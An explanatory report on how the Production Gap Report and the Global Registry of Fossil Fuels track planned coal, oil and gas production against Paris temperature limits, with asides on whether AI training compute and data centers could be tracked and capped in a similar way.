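# Tracking planned fossil fuel production, and whether planned AI compute could be tracked the same way

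## What is being tracked, and against what limit?

Tracking fossil fuel production means recording how much coal, oil and gas countries and companies hold, extract and intend to extract, usually to compare the total with a limit on global warming. The best-known comparison is in the Production Gap Report's *2025 Report* (2025), the latest in a series that compares governments' planned production with what the temperature limits of the 2015 Paris Agreement would allow. The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels is a public database of reserves and production that converts both into carbon dioxide (CO2). Some people worried about artificial intelligence want to limit the most capable systems in a similar way, by limiting the computation that goes into them. A public record of planned data centers and planned training might help them as these two sources help climate campaigners. Whether it could depends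 largely on what the climate trackers count and what limit they compare it with.

### Limiting supply and limiting demand

Governments can limit the production of a harmful product (supply-side policy) or its use (demand-side policy). They reduce demand for fossil fuels by taxing carbon, setting efficiency standards for cars or subsidising wind farms. They limit supply by no longer issuing exploration licences, capping extraction or withdrawing subsidies from drillers. Climate policy has mostly targeted demand, though Denmark, France and a few other countries have promised to limit future production or cancel licensing rounds.

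Campaigners for supply limits think this is a mistake. The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative's *Submission in response to the call for inputs* (2023), a paper for a UN review of climate progress, lists the advantages they see in such limits: lower administrative costs, more certainty about the result and a better chance of winning public support. The lower costs are easy to believe, since a state has far fewer mines and wells to supervise than cars and boilers.

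The standard objection to restricting supply is leakage. If one country leaves its oil in the ground, the world price rises a little and producers elsewhere pump more, which cancels part of the cut. Demand-side policy has the same weakness, because when one country burns less, the price falls and others burn more. That is an argument for restricting supply and demand together, and the initiative wants governments to "cut with both halves of the scissors".

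Under UN rules, countries count emissions where the fuel is burned. An exporter can therefore meet its climate target while opening new fields, because the CO2 from the exported fuel is counted in the buyer's emissions. Very few national climate plans mention fossil fuel production, as the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative complains, so together they don't show how much coal, oil and gas the world intends to extract.

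### Why the Paris Agreement names a temperature and no fuels

Under Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, countries aim to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C. The term "fossil fuel" does not appear in the treaty. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), negotiators cut even a line urging less international support for high-emission investments.

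The omission goes back to the start of the climate talks in 1990. Van Asselt and Kulovesi (2017), in *Seizing the opportunity*, trace it to several causes. Governments guard their sovereignty over natural resources. Developing countries feared that international obligations would hold back their growth. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, stressed scientific uncertainty and worked to keep any mention of energy out of the 1992 framework convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The convention does mention fossil fuels, but mainly to ask parties to consider the position of countries that depend on income from them.

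Other governments tried to go further. Vanuatu, speaking for small island states, proposed a ban on subsidising activities that contribute to climate change, and Sweden proposed ending fossil fuel subsidies by 2000, but neither proposal was adopted. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol listed phasing out such subsidies among the measures rich countries might take, but did not require it. Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own "nationally determined contribution", a statement of the emissions cuts it intends to make, and chooses how to make them.

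World Politics Review's *To Tackle Climate Change, Keep Fossil Fuels in the Ground* attributes the omission to a deliberate choice by governments, encouraged by industry lobbyists. Lobbying is probably only part of the explanation. Even governments that favoured action accepted treaties that let each country choose its own measures, and a rule about coal mines would not fit naturally in such a treaty.

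At the COP28 conference in Dubai in 2023, governments agreed for the first time to "transition away from fossil fuels". At COP31 in Antalya, which ended on 22 November 2026, they could not agree to repeat that commitment. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the European Union threatened to walk out unless the closing text contained the phrase, and that many developing countries would have adopted the text without it. They write for an advocacy network critical of the EU, but Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also records the failure to agree the pact.

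The International Court of Justice has gone further than negotiators. In an advisory opinion, it called 1.5 °C the "primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement and held that a state's failure to act on fossil fuel production can breach international law. It set no figure for production, so anyone who wants one has to derive it from the temperature goal.

### From a temperature to a quantity

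A temperature limit corresponds to a limit on total CO2 emissions, because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, and the year of emission matters little. The carbon budget is what remains of that total, the CO2 that people can still emit with a stated chance of staying below the temperature limit.

Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that 130 billion tonnes can still be emitted from the start of 2026 for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over the decade 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26 °C. Changes in methane, soot and other pollutants will probably use up 0.10 °C of that. Dividing the remaining 0.16 °C by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 355 billion tonnes, counted from the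 middle of that decade. People had emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks use up about 7 billion more. With these rounded inputs, about 135 billion tonnes remain, close to the published figure.

The size of the budget depends on the stated chance of staying within the temperature limit. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the same source gives only 30 billion tonnes, less than the world emits in a year. The percentages reflect uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to CO2. They leave out uncertainty about the other pollutants, which could move the budget by around 200 billion tonnes in either direction, more than the entire remaining budget for 1.5 °C.

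The most recent estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5 °C is slightly higher, at 150 billion tonnes, in Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published on 10 November. That is less than four years of emissions at the total of 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026. The previous edition, from the Global Carbon Project, gave 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C as of January 2026, 525 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,055 billion for 2 °C.

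The two groups of scientists counted from the same month, but their estimates differed by 40 billion tonnes, or about a year of emissions. The estimate of 130 billion tonnes was the same a year earlier, even though the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in the meantime, because a reassessment found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected. The choice of temperature limit makes a much larger difference. Going from 1.5 °C to 2 °C multiplies the budget by six, and no measurement can settle which limit governments should aim for.

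The world is close to passing the lower limit, 1.5 °C. The UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach "inevitable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Once the world passes the limit, returning below it will require removing CO2 from the air, and comparing a production plan with 1.5 °C will show how much the plan would add to the overshoot.

### Stocks, flows and plans

A carbon budget is measured in tonnes of CO2, so anyone comparing fossil fuels with it must first convert barrels of oil, tonnes of coal and cubic metres of gas into the CO2 that burning them releases. They must then choose what to count.

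Stocks are the fossil fuels still in the ground. They are usually measured as reserves, the part of a deposit that companies can extract at a profit with current prices and technology. Reserves can therefore grow when the price of oil rises, even if no one finds new deposits. In 2023 the treaty initiative put the emissions from burning all reserves at more than seven times the carbon budget at the time. That ratio is slightly misleading, since companies will never extract some of those reserves, and it doesn't show when they would extract the rest. A narrower measure, developed reserves, covers only fields and mines that already produce or for which the owner has taken the final investment decision. Owners have already invested money in these and are much less likely to abandon them.

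Flows are the amounts of fossil fuel extracted each year. They are the easiest to check, because fuel is sold, shipped and taxed. They also translate almost directly into emissions, which the Global Carbon Budget projects at 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for 2026. But flow data describe a year that is over or nearly over, so they come too late to change that year's production.

Plans are what producers intend to extract in later years. They are the most useful of the three for anyone hoping to change the outcome, but also the least certain, because governments revise them and companies miss them. Plans are also harder than stocks to compare with a carbon budget. A budget of 150 billion tonnes has no dates, so to judge a plan for 2030, analysts need a pathway, a year-by-year schedule that keeps the total within the budget. Many pathways fit the same budget, differing in how soon the cuts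 begin and how much CO2 people later remove from the air. The finding that governments plan to produce more than double the 1.5 °C-consistent amount in 2030 depends on which pathways analysts chose.

There used to be little public data on this. Private companies hold most of the information on reserves, according to the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, and estimates of the emissions they contain vary widely with the method. These gaps matter most to the treaty initiative, which proposes a binding agreement to end the expansion of coal, oil and gas, phase out existing production fairly and pay for poorer countries' transition. According to the Fossil Fuel Treaty's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, 30 countries are now developing the treaty. The initiative wants governments to report their reserves and their current and projected production to a public registry, because national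 climate plans leave these out and a phase-out needs a starting figure.

### Compute as the thing to count

For AI, the quantity that could be tracked is compute, which means the computing work used to train or run AI models, or the capacity to do that work. Compute comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which companies install in data centers by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Data centers use so much electricity that the industry describes their size by power capacity, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts).

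Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of the largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. The 96 data centers on its list have a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. By comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 gigawatts.

Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt, much as coal and gas differ in how much CO2 they release per unit of heat. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest on the list by power, has about a tenth more power than Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, but about a quarter less computing capacity. Epoch AI compares their capacity by converting both into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

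It is harder to determine what the chips are used for. Training creates a model by processing a mass of data on a large number of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users. The same data center can do both, as well as run experiments. Most oil is burned no matter who buys it, but a gigawatt of AI capacity may be used either to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, or to answer everyday questions.

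People therefore measure training in a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, could in principle perform about 10^21 per second. If a company used the whole site for a single 30-day training run, and the chips reached 40% of their theoretical speed, the run would use about 10^27 FLOP. A data center's capacity limits what a company could train there but doesn't show what it will train.

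People who want to limit frontier AI fear that very capable systems will escape human control or give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. They focus on compute because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because advanced chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make and large data centers are hard to hide. A finished model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Several laws already attach duties to models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. A cap on training compute would be a supply-side policy because it would restrict the making of frontier models but not their use.

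The comparison with fossil fuels is imperfect. Burning a tonne of a given coal will release the same amount of CO2 in ten years as it does now, but a given number of FLOP yields more capability every year because researchers keep finding better methods. A fixed cap on compute therefore limits capability less each year.

### What a gap measure needs

Comparing plans with a limit requires a quantity that outsiders can count, knowledge of what producers intend to do, and a limit that the parties concerned accept. The quantity must rise and fall with the harm, as tonnes of CO2 do. Analysts must learn of plans early enough for someone to change them, so a record of finished mines or AI models is not enough. The limit must be in the same unit as the plans, or in one that analysts can convert, and it carries more weight if it comes from someone other than the people making the comparison. Climate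 analysts take theirs from a treaty that nearly every government joined. Without such a limit, analysts can still report that plans are growing, but they have nothing to measure an excess against.

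## How does the Production Gap Report measure the gap, and how reliable is the figure?

The Production Gap Report is published by three research institutes, the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), Climate Analytics and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). According to their *Press release for the 2025 Production Gap Report* (2025), governments plan to produce 120% more coal, oil and gas in 2030 than is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and 77% more than is consistent with limiting it to 2 °C.

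The report's percentages are easy to misread. Plans that are 120% more than the limit are 2.2 times the limit. But on *The Production Gap Report 2025*, a web page about the report from its lead institute, SEI, Broekhoff, Ghosh and Burton (2025) write that governments plan "120% the volume" consistent with 1.5 °C, which would exceed the limit by only a fifth. A caption on the same page correctly has "120% more".

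The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) co-published the four earlier editions with SEI, IISD and a changing group of other institutes. Inside Climate News' *Top Fossil Fuel Producing Nations Plan to Blow Past Climate Targets* reports that the 2025 edition came out independently of UNEP. Neither the article nor the press release gives a reason. Some writers still credit the UN. For example, Age of Transformation's *When the boom hits the wall* calls it "the latest United Nations Production Gap Report".

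UNEP's absence may affect the report's standing more than its arithmetic, because governments find it harder to dismiss a figure they had the chance to correct. More than 80 experts from 30 countries contributed to or reviewed the 2023 edition (SEI, Climate Analytics, E3G, IISD and UNEP's *Production Gap Report 2023*, 2023), as did the officials who represent governments at the UN climate convention. SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD's *About This Report* (2025) mentions outside peer review and more than 50 experts for the new edition, but no review by governments.

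### Adding up the national plans

The *Online Appendix to the 2023 Production Gap Report* (SEI, Climate Analytics, E3G, IISD and UNEP, 2023) gives the full calculation. The 2025 edition applies the same method to plans published up to August 2025.

The analysts start with documents in which governments or state bodies say how much coal, oil and gas their country will extract. For the 2023 edition, they found usable documents for 19 of the 20 countries studied, all but South Africa. Those 19 countries produced about 80% of the world's fossil fuels in 2021. Coverage is highest for coal, at 93% of production (nine countries), compared with 74% for oil (17 countries) and 72% for gas (18 countries).

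The documents use tonnes, barrels a day, cubic metres and several other units, so the analysts convert everything into exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is roughly the energy in 45 million tonnes of coal. Where a document has figures only for every fifth year, the analysts estimate the years in between by drawing a straight line from one figure to the next.

Many documents also stop long before 2050. Australia's oil projections ended in 2028. To extend them, the analysts use growth rates from the International Energy Agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which models what will happen under policies that governments have already adopted or are preparing. If the scenario projects a 10% fall in a country's oil output over five years, the analysts take 10% off the last figure that the government published.

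The Production Gap Report then scales the total up to the whole world, using the same IEA scenario. In that scenario, the 17 oil countries account for 76% of world production in 2030. The 2023 edition's world total for oil that year is about 218 EJ, of which 76%, or about 166 EJ, comes from the 17 countries' plans. The other 52 EJ are an assumption about the rest of the world and do not come from any government's plan.

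The analysts call their method of extending the plans conservative because governments plan more production than the IEA scenario contains. That seems fair, but scaling the 17 countries' plans up to a global total raises the estimate. If those countries plan 15% more oil than the IEA expects of them, the calculation also adds 15% to the IEA's figure for every other country.

Scaling can also move the total when countries' plans have hardly changed. SEI, IISD, ODI, E3G and UNEP's *The Production Gap* (2021), the appendix to the third edition, describes how this happened with oil. The IEA had raised its estimate of the studied countries' future share of the market, so the analysts scaled up those countries' plans by less, and the global estimate fell. The analysts said they would consider other methods. In 2023 they added four countries but kept the scaling.

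The result is what they call the government plans and projections pathway, an estimate of world production of each fuel up to 2050.

### Where the limit comes from

The limit comes from computer models that calculate the cheapest way to run the world's energy and land use while keeping warming below a given level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, collected hundreds of scenarios from such models for its Sixth Assessment Report. Each scenario includes the supply of coal, oil and gas over the century.

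The analysts begin with two groups of scenarios. The first contains 97 that have a better than 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C in 2100 and that exceed this level only slightly, if at all, on the way. The second contains 310 with a better than 67% chance of never passing 2 °C. They then remove any scenario that fails one of these tests:

- Between 2040 and 2060 it must remove, on average, less than 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by burning plants for energy and burying the CO2, and less than 3.6 billion by growing forests.
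- Over the same years it must store less than 8.6 billion tonnes a year underground, counting CO2 from fossil fuels, from plants and from the air.
- Cuts must start at once. In some scenarios countries merely follow current policies or pledges until 2030, and the analysts drop these.
- Greenhouse gas emissions must reach net zero by 2100, or be clearly on course to do so.

Of the scenarios, 36 of the 97 for 1.5 °C and 64 of the 310 for 2 °C pass. The analysts set the limit for each fuel and year at the median of those that pass. In the median 1.5 °C pathway, coal production falls by 78% between 2020 and 2030, gas by 29% and oil by 10%.

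The Production Gap Report limits bioenergy and new forests because both compete for land and can harm biodiversity. Its limit on underground carbon storage comes from an estimate that allows for financial, contractual and institutional obstacles. About 80% of pilot projects for capturing and storing carbon over the past 30 years have failed, according to the report, and in 2023 working projects put less than 0.01 billion tonnes a year into dedicated storage. Yet by mid-century, the scenarios that meet these limits capture an average of 2.1 billion tonnes a year from burning fossil fuels and remove more than 5 billion from the air through forests and newer methods. If that does not happen, the scenarios allow too much fossil fuel production and the real gap is larger.

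### From three fuels to one percentage

In the 2025 edition, planned production in 2030 exceeds the 1.5 °C pathway by 500% for coal, 31% for oil and 92% for gas. To combine these into the headline figure of 120%, the report converts the production of each fuel into the greenhouse gas emissions from extracting and burning it. These include methane and nitrous oxide from production, expressed as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over 100 years (CO2eq). The headline figure therefore differs from the simple average of the three percentages, which is 208%.

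Readers can redo the calculation using the 2023 edition, which puts planned coal production 150 EJ, or 460%, above the limit. Dividing 150 EJ by 4.6 gives a coal limit of about 33 EJ. The same method gives limits of about 169 EJ for oil and 93 EJ for gas. The table below combines these limits with the 2025 gaps.

| Fuel | 1.5 °C level in 2030 (EJ) | Billion tonnes CO2eq per EJ | Emissions at the 1.5 °C level (billion tonnes) | Planned excess, 2025 edition | Excess emissions (billion tonnes) |
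|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 33 | 0.098 | 3.2 | 500% | 16.0 |
| Oil | 169 | 0.069 | 11.7 | 31% | 3.6 |
| Gas | 93 | 0.058 | 5.4 | 92% | 5.0 |
| Total | 295 | | 20.3 | 121% | 24.6 |

The total of 121% matches the published figure. The same calculation for 2 °C combines gaps of 330% for coal, 16% for oil and 33% for gas into the published 77%. Those three gaps come from Climate & Capitalism's *1.5º out of reach* (2025), which reprints much of the executive summary.

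Coal accounts for almost two thirds of the excess emissions, although it supplies only about a ninth of the energy in the 1.5 °C pathway for 2030. The 120% figure therefore reflects planned coal production more than planned oil production.

The emission factors don't affect the gap for any single fuel, because the analysts apply the same factors to plans and limits. They do affect the total somewhat, because they determine how much weight coal gets relative to oil and gas, although the 2023 appendix says they don't affect the size of the gap. If the gap were measured in energy instead of emissions, the 2025 figure would be a little over 100%. Realistic changes to the factors matter much less. With the 2021 edition's factors, which covered only CO2 from burning, the gap is about 124%.

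### Comparing the editions

| Edition | Plans above the 1.5 °C level in 2030 | Plans above the 2 °C level in 2030 | Countries studied | UNEP a co-publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120%, later corrected to 110% | 52%, later corrected to 46% | 8 | yes |
| 2020 (special report) | – | – | – | yes |
| 2021 | about 110% | about 45% | 15 | yes |
| 2023 | 110% | 69% | 20 | yes |
| 2025 | 120% | 77% | 20 | no |

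In 2021, SEI, IISD, ODI, E3G and UNEP measured the change in the gap since 2019, skipping the 2020 special report. They also corrected the 2019 figure, which had overstated India's plans because they had misread the unit in an Indian government forecast of coal production. They put planned world production for 2030 only 0.5% below the corrected 2019 figure and left the limits unchanged, which gives the approximate percentages for 2021.

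With the correction, the gap stayed at about 110% through three assessments and then widened. The published headline figure was 120% in both 2019 and 2025, so comparing only those two figures would suggest that nothing has changed.

SEI, Climate Analytics, E3G, IISD and UNEP warn that their 2021 and 2023 figures don't compare well. Between those two editions they added countries, began to count emissions from production, replaced the IPCC's 2018 scenarios with newer ones and introduced most of the tests for selecting scenarios. These changes largely cancelled out for the 1.5 °C gap, but the 2 °C gap rose from about 45% to 69%. Most of that rise probably comes from the new production limit for 2 °C, which was particularly affected by dropping scenarios with delayed action.

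The 2023 and 2025 reports are much easier to compare. Planned coal production for 2030 rose by 7% and planned gas production by 5%. If the limits stayed the same, a 7% rise takes coal from 5.6 to 6.0 times its limit, which matches the published increase from 460% to 500% above the limit. The gas figures are also consistent with unchanged limits. So the gap widened because governments planned to produce more, by about 5% for all fuels together. *The Gap Between Climate Targets and Fossil Fuel Production* (Drugmand, 2025) quotes Emily Ghosh, a lead author on the Production Gap Report, describing the gap as "close to 10 percent higher" than in 2023. This is consistent with the 5% rise because she was comparing the excess over the limits, not total planned production.

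### What the countries plan

In the 2025 edition, 17 of the 20 countries plan to increase production of at least one fossil fuel by 2030, and 13 plan significant increases in gas production. Eleven expect to produce more of at least one fuel in 2030 than they expected two years earlier.

Inside Climate News reports that the largest changes since 2023 came from China, which now expects its coal mining to decline more slowly, and the United States, which expects faster growth in gas. US projections for 2030 rose by 9% for oil and 12% for gas. According to Drugmand, Russia expects its coal production to grow by 20% and its gas production by 25% by 2030.

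A few countries are moving the other way. Germany now expects to phase out coal faster than it previously did. Six of the 20 countries are working on scenarios that would align their production with net-zero targets, up from four in 2023, with Brazil and Colombia the new additions. These are still modelling exercises, and a government can commission one without cancelling any wells.

The US figures were already out of date when the report was published. They come from the latest outlook of the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, and that outlook left out most of the Trump administration's measures to promote fossil fuels. Neil Grant of Climate Analytics, a co-author, told Drugmand that the gap would grow if the administration acted on its rhetoric.

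### How good are the national figures?

Some of the source documents can only loosely be called plans. The 2023 edition notes that they differ in detail, certainty and intent, and its appendix lists them country by country.

China matters most, since it mines more than half of the world's coal. Its government publishes no production forecast, so the analysts used outlooks by research institutes of two state oil companies, CNPC and Sinopec. The outlooks don't forecast coal production either, so the analysts took their scenarios for coal consumption, used Sinopec's import forecast to work out production, and averaged the results. The institutes are deeply involved in Chinese energy policy, so their outlooks are a fair guide to official thinking. Still, the headline figure depends more on these outlooks than on any other documents, even though they are oil companies' estimates of coal consumption.

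For several Gulf states, the analysts used capacity targets to estimate production. They assumed that oil production in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates would grow in step with the capacity their state companies plan to build, and they derived Qatar's gas production from its planned export terminals. OPEC members often produce less than they could in order to support the price, so the oil assumption probably overstates production.

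Mexico's energy ministry had not updated its long-term forecast since 2018, and the forecast's numbers for 2018–2021 had already proved wrong. The analysts applied the forecast's growth rates to actual production in 2021. For Saudi oil, they averaged two scenarios from a prospectus that the state company Aramco had written for investors.

Other choices make the total lower. Canada's regulator published three scenarios, and the report uses the one in which Canada reaches net zero, because that target is law. The Chinese companies' outlooks assume that China will become carbon neutral by 2060. The "plans" for these two countries therefore already include climate policies that may not succeed. Some errors raise the total and others lower it, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

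The 2023 edition also gives the gas gap for 2 °C in 2030 as both 53 EJ and 26%, but 26% would be about 35 EJ. The headline figure fits the percentage, so 53 EJ looks like a misprint.

The analysts are hardly to blame for most of this, since they have repeatedly asked governments to publish their production plans regularly and in a consistent form. Until governments do, anyone who wants a world total has to assemble it from investor documents and old forecasts.

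### How much depends on the scenarios?

The choice of scenarios probably affects the result more than any weakness in the national figures. In 2023, when the median gap for 1.5 °C was 110%, the middle half of the 36 scenarios gave gaps between 85% and 150%. For oil alone, the range was 19% to 62%. The rise from 110% to 120% is real, because the analysts measured both years against the same limit, but it is small compared with the spread across scenarios. Governments certainly plan to produce far more than the 1.5 °C scenarios allow, but it is less certain that they plan to produce more than double.

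The range may be too narrow because all 36 scenarios come from only five families of models. The REMIND family supplies 16 of them and the MESSAGE family supplies 11, five of which are variants of a single scenario. The median therefore depends partly on how many runs each modelling team submitted.

The models also differ in which fuel they cut first to keep warming to 1.5 °C. In one prominent scenario, people use much less energy, and oil production falls by 47% between 2020 and 2030. In another, which relies on a very fast expansion of renewables, oil falls by 3% in the same period and coal by 90%.

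The IEA's scenario for net zero emissions by 2050 cuts coal by only 39% between 2020 and 2030, half as much as the median pathway, and cuts oil by 14% and gas by 15%. If this scenario were the limit, the 2025 headline figure would be about 70% instead of 120%, based on a rough calculation from the published percentages. This does not show the median to be wrong, since the IEA's scenario allows more energy emissions this decade and needs them to fall faster after 2030. But a minister from a coal-producing country could credibly cite the scenario to argue that the gap is much smaller.

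The limits are also out of date, because the scenarios assume that the world began cutting production around 2020, but production kept rising. The 2025 Production Gap Report acknowledges that even with rapid action "fossil fuel production in 2030 will likely exceed the levels" in its 1.5 °C scenarios, as quoted by Climate & Capitalism. If production did fall to those levels by 2030, the total extracted over the decade would still be too high.

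New scenarios could raise or lower the limits. If modellers kept to the same carbon budget, the extra emissions since 2020 would leave less of it for later years, and the limits would have to fall. If they accepted a longer overshoot of 1.5 °C, they could allow more production in 2030, and the gap would shrink even if no government changed its plans.

### Plans that may never happen

Countries may sell less fuel than they plan to produce. Age of Transformation calls the expansion described in the 2025 edition a "paper boom" and argues that much of it may fail commercially. If demand for oil and gas falls, the planned wells will be unprofitable and companies won't drill them.

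In the 2023 Production Gap Report, planned production between 2030 and 2050 was 11–16% higher than in the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, where demand for coal, oil and gas peaks before 2030. The report notes that some governments keep expanding production because they are confident of being among the last producers in a shrinking market. They can't all be right, but the total includes all their plans, so it is probably too high as a prediction.

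Grant answered this objection when he presented the 2025 edition to reporters. He argued that either fossil fuel use stays high for years, in line with the plans, or it falls quickly and governments are unprepared for the loss of sales. He told Inside Climate News that the result would be "either climate chaos or significant negative economic impacts".

This is a good argument for publishing the figure, but making it means conceding that the figure doesn't predict emissions. The figure measures how far governments' production plans conflict with their climate goals, and that conflict does damage whether governments abandon the plans or the goals. Plans also affect how much fuel is produced. State-owned companies control half of the world's oil and gas production and more than half of its coal, so many of these governments can carry out their plans. Tax breaks and subsidies lower the cost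 of extraction, which increases supply, lowers prices and raises demand, as the energy analyst Ira Joseph of Columbia University pointed out in the same article.

Commercial failures would also have to cut planned production by a very large amount to close the gap. The Production Gap Report finds that planned production in 2030 is 35% above the level implied by countries' climate pledges. Even if production fell to that level, it would still be over 60% above the 1.5 °C pathway.

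The objection is weakest for coal, which makes up most of the gap. The 2025 plans for coal amount to about 9 billion tonnes in 2030, compared with a 1.5 °C level of about 1.5 billion. The world mined 9.1 billion tonnes in 2024, according to the IEA's *Coal 2025* (2025), and the agency expected the same for 2025. Coal production would therefore match the plans if it stayed about where it is, without any new market.

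## What does the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels record, and who was meant to run it?

Governments have no duty to publish their fossil fuel production plans, so the Production Gap Report's analysts have to work out many countries' plans from investor documents and old forecasts. The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative wanted an official registry, a database that governments would fill with their own declarations. *A Global Registry of Fossil Fuels* (Byrnes, 2020), a white paper for the initiative, proposed that the UN host the registry and that campaign groups first build a prototype from public data.

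What people now call the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels is a prototype for an official registry that does not exist. Despite its name, the prototype is a tracker, a database that outsiders compile from public evidence.

### What governments were to report

Under Byrnes's proposal, each government would report four quantities, broken down by company:

- developed reserves, in which companies have already committed to investing
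- other reserves, which companies could extract at a profit but have not yet committed to extracting
- licensed resources, meaning deposits in areas where a company has permission to explore
- past production, with a new figure every year

The registry excludes deposits that no one has a licence to explore, because their size is too uncertain and because developed reserves alone contain more carbon than the Paris limits allow. If a government later issued a licence, the deposit would enter the registry.

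Byrnes included licensed resources because whether a deposit counts as a reserve or a resource depends on the price. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, some deposits became unprofitable and no longer counted as reserves. A registry that covers both categories keeps such deposits on record either way. It also lets governments avoid a long negotiation over a common definition of reserves.

The list does not include production plans, although the white paper opens with the production gap. Byrnes preferred developed reserves as a guide to future production because they "may be less susceptible to creative accounting" than plans that governments declare. A government can easily announce a lower plan to look responsible or a higher one to attract investors. Developed reserves grow only when a company commits money to a particular field or mine, and rigs and mine shafts are hard to hide or fake.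 Once the owner has spent the money, it has good reason to keep extracting as long as the price covers the running costs. Developed reserves also show the most the world could extract if nobody opened another field or mine.

This reasoning works well for large mines and offshore fields, but less well for shale. Companies approve shale wells one at a time, so developed shale reserves cover only wells already drilled. Those wells run down within a few years, so much of what US drillers intend to produce in 2030 would not appear in those reserves. Outsiders also cannot see how much coal is left in a mine, so a government could distort that estimate even if it could not hide the mine.

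As a check, Byrnes proposed that each government fill in two tables. One would list the reserves, resources and production on its territory. The other would list what companies headquartered in the country hold anywhere in the world, and the projects its public finance institutions have invested in. If a French company had a licence for a field in Angola, for example, the field would appear in Angola's first table and France's second, and anyone could compare the two entries.

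This check works only when different governments fill in the two tables, though. When a state company extracts oil at home, the same government fills in both. State companies produce so much of the world's oil and gas that the second table would only repeat the first for a large part of the total.

Byrnes listed four possible hosts: the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the secretariat of the UN climate convention, a group of international bodies or a new secretariat. Governments already report in this way to a UN register of conventional arms and to a secretariat for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Byrnes advised against letting each country keep its own records, because this had made some registers, such as the one for objects launched into space, harder to use. A few willing countries would start, perhaps by listing their developed reserves in their national climate plans, and diplomats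 would then try to bring in the rest.

### Building the prototype

The treaty initiative invited bids for the prototype, and Carbon Tracker and Global Energy Monitor won the contract in February 2021. Carbon Tracker is a London think tank that studies how the move away from fossil fuels affects financial markets. Global Energy Monitor, based in San Francisco, keeps public databases of coal mines, oil and gas fields and power plants. When they began work, Carbon Tracker said the ultimate goal was a registry led by countries and hosted by the UN. It also expected the database to inform negotiations for a fossil fuel treaty.

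The two organisations planned to launch the registry just before the COP26 climate conference in November 2021. They had only a prototype ready by then, and they presented it at the conference as guests of the Danish delegation. Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources* for that event includes supportive statements from ministers of France, Luxembourg and Sweden. Carole Dieschbourg, then Luxembourg's environment minister, expected the registry to make a major contribution, "especially if it is adopted by governments". The registry launched publicly in New York on 19 September 2022, during the UN General Assembly.

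### From barrels to tonnes of CO2

The registry converts every volume of fuel to CO2 equivalent (CO2e), so that a user can compare a single oil field with the carbon budget. Its *Emissions Methodology* explains the conversion, which mainly uses standard factors from the IPCC.

For oil, the model converts mass to energy at 40.2 to 44.8 terajoules per thousand tonnes of crude, then energy to emissions at 71.1 to 75.5 tonnes of CO2e per terajoule. Multiplying the two low values gives about 2.9 tonnes of CO2e per tonne of oil, and multiplying the two high values gives about 3.4. The model then subtracts the share of oil that ends up in products that aren't burned, such as asphalt and lubricants. The model uses a share of 12%, which lowers the range to about 2.5 to 3.0 tonnes. The 12% comes from US data, because no public source has figures for each country. Byrnes cites another estimate of 8%.

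The range for gas is narrower. Burning a million cubic metres releases between 1,950 and 2,100 tonnes of CO2e, and the model assumes that 3% of gas goes unburned.

The registry also covers emissions from extracting and transporting fuel. For oil, it uses country-level estimates from a Stanford University model with up to 60 inputs describing how producers extract the crude. For gas, it combines two IEA datasets, one with anonymous figures for 1,155 projects and one with methane emissions by country. Methane makes up 60–80% of the extraction and transport emissions for gas, depending on how analysts convert it to CO2 equivalent.

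Coal is the hardest fuel to estimate because its quality varies widely. The IPCC's range for lignite, a low-grade coal, has a 400% margin, compared with 18% for crude oil. To narrow this, the modellers use Global Energy Monitor's data on the output and coal type of more than 2,300 mines. The model picks one of nine possible IPCC values at random for each mine, then adds up the country's mines. It repeats this 5,000 times and uses the middle 90% of the totals as the range. The average range for a country is 25%, but Germany's is 72% because it mines mostly lignite.

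These ranges are probably too narrow, because picking a separate value for every mine lets high and low guesses cancel out across a country. But neighbouring mines often produce similar coal, so if the guess is too low for one, it is probably too low for the others.

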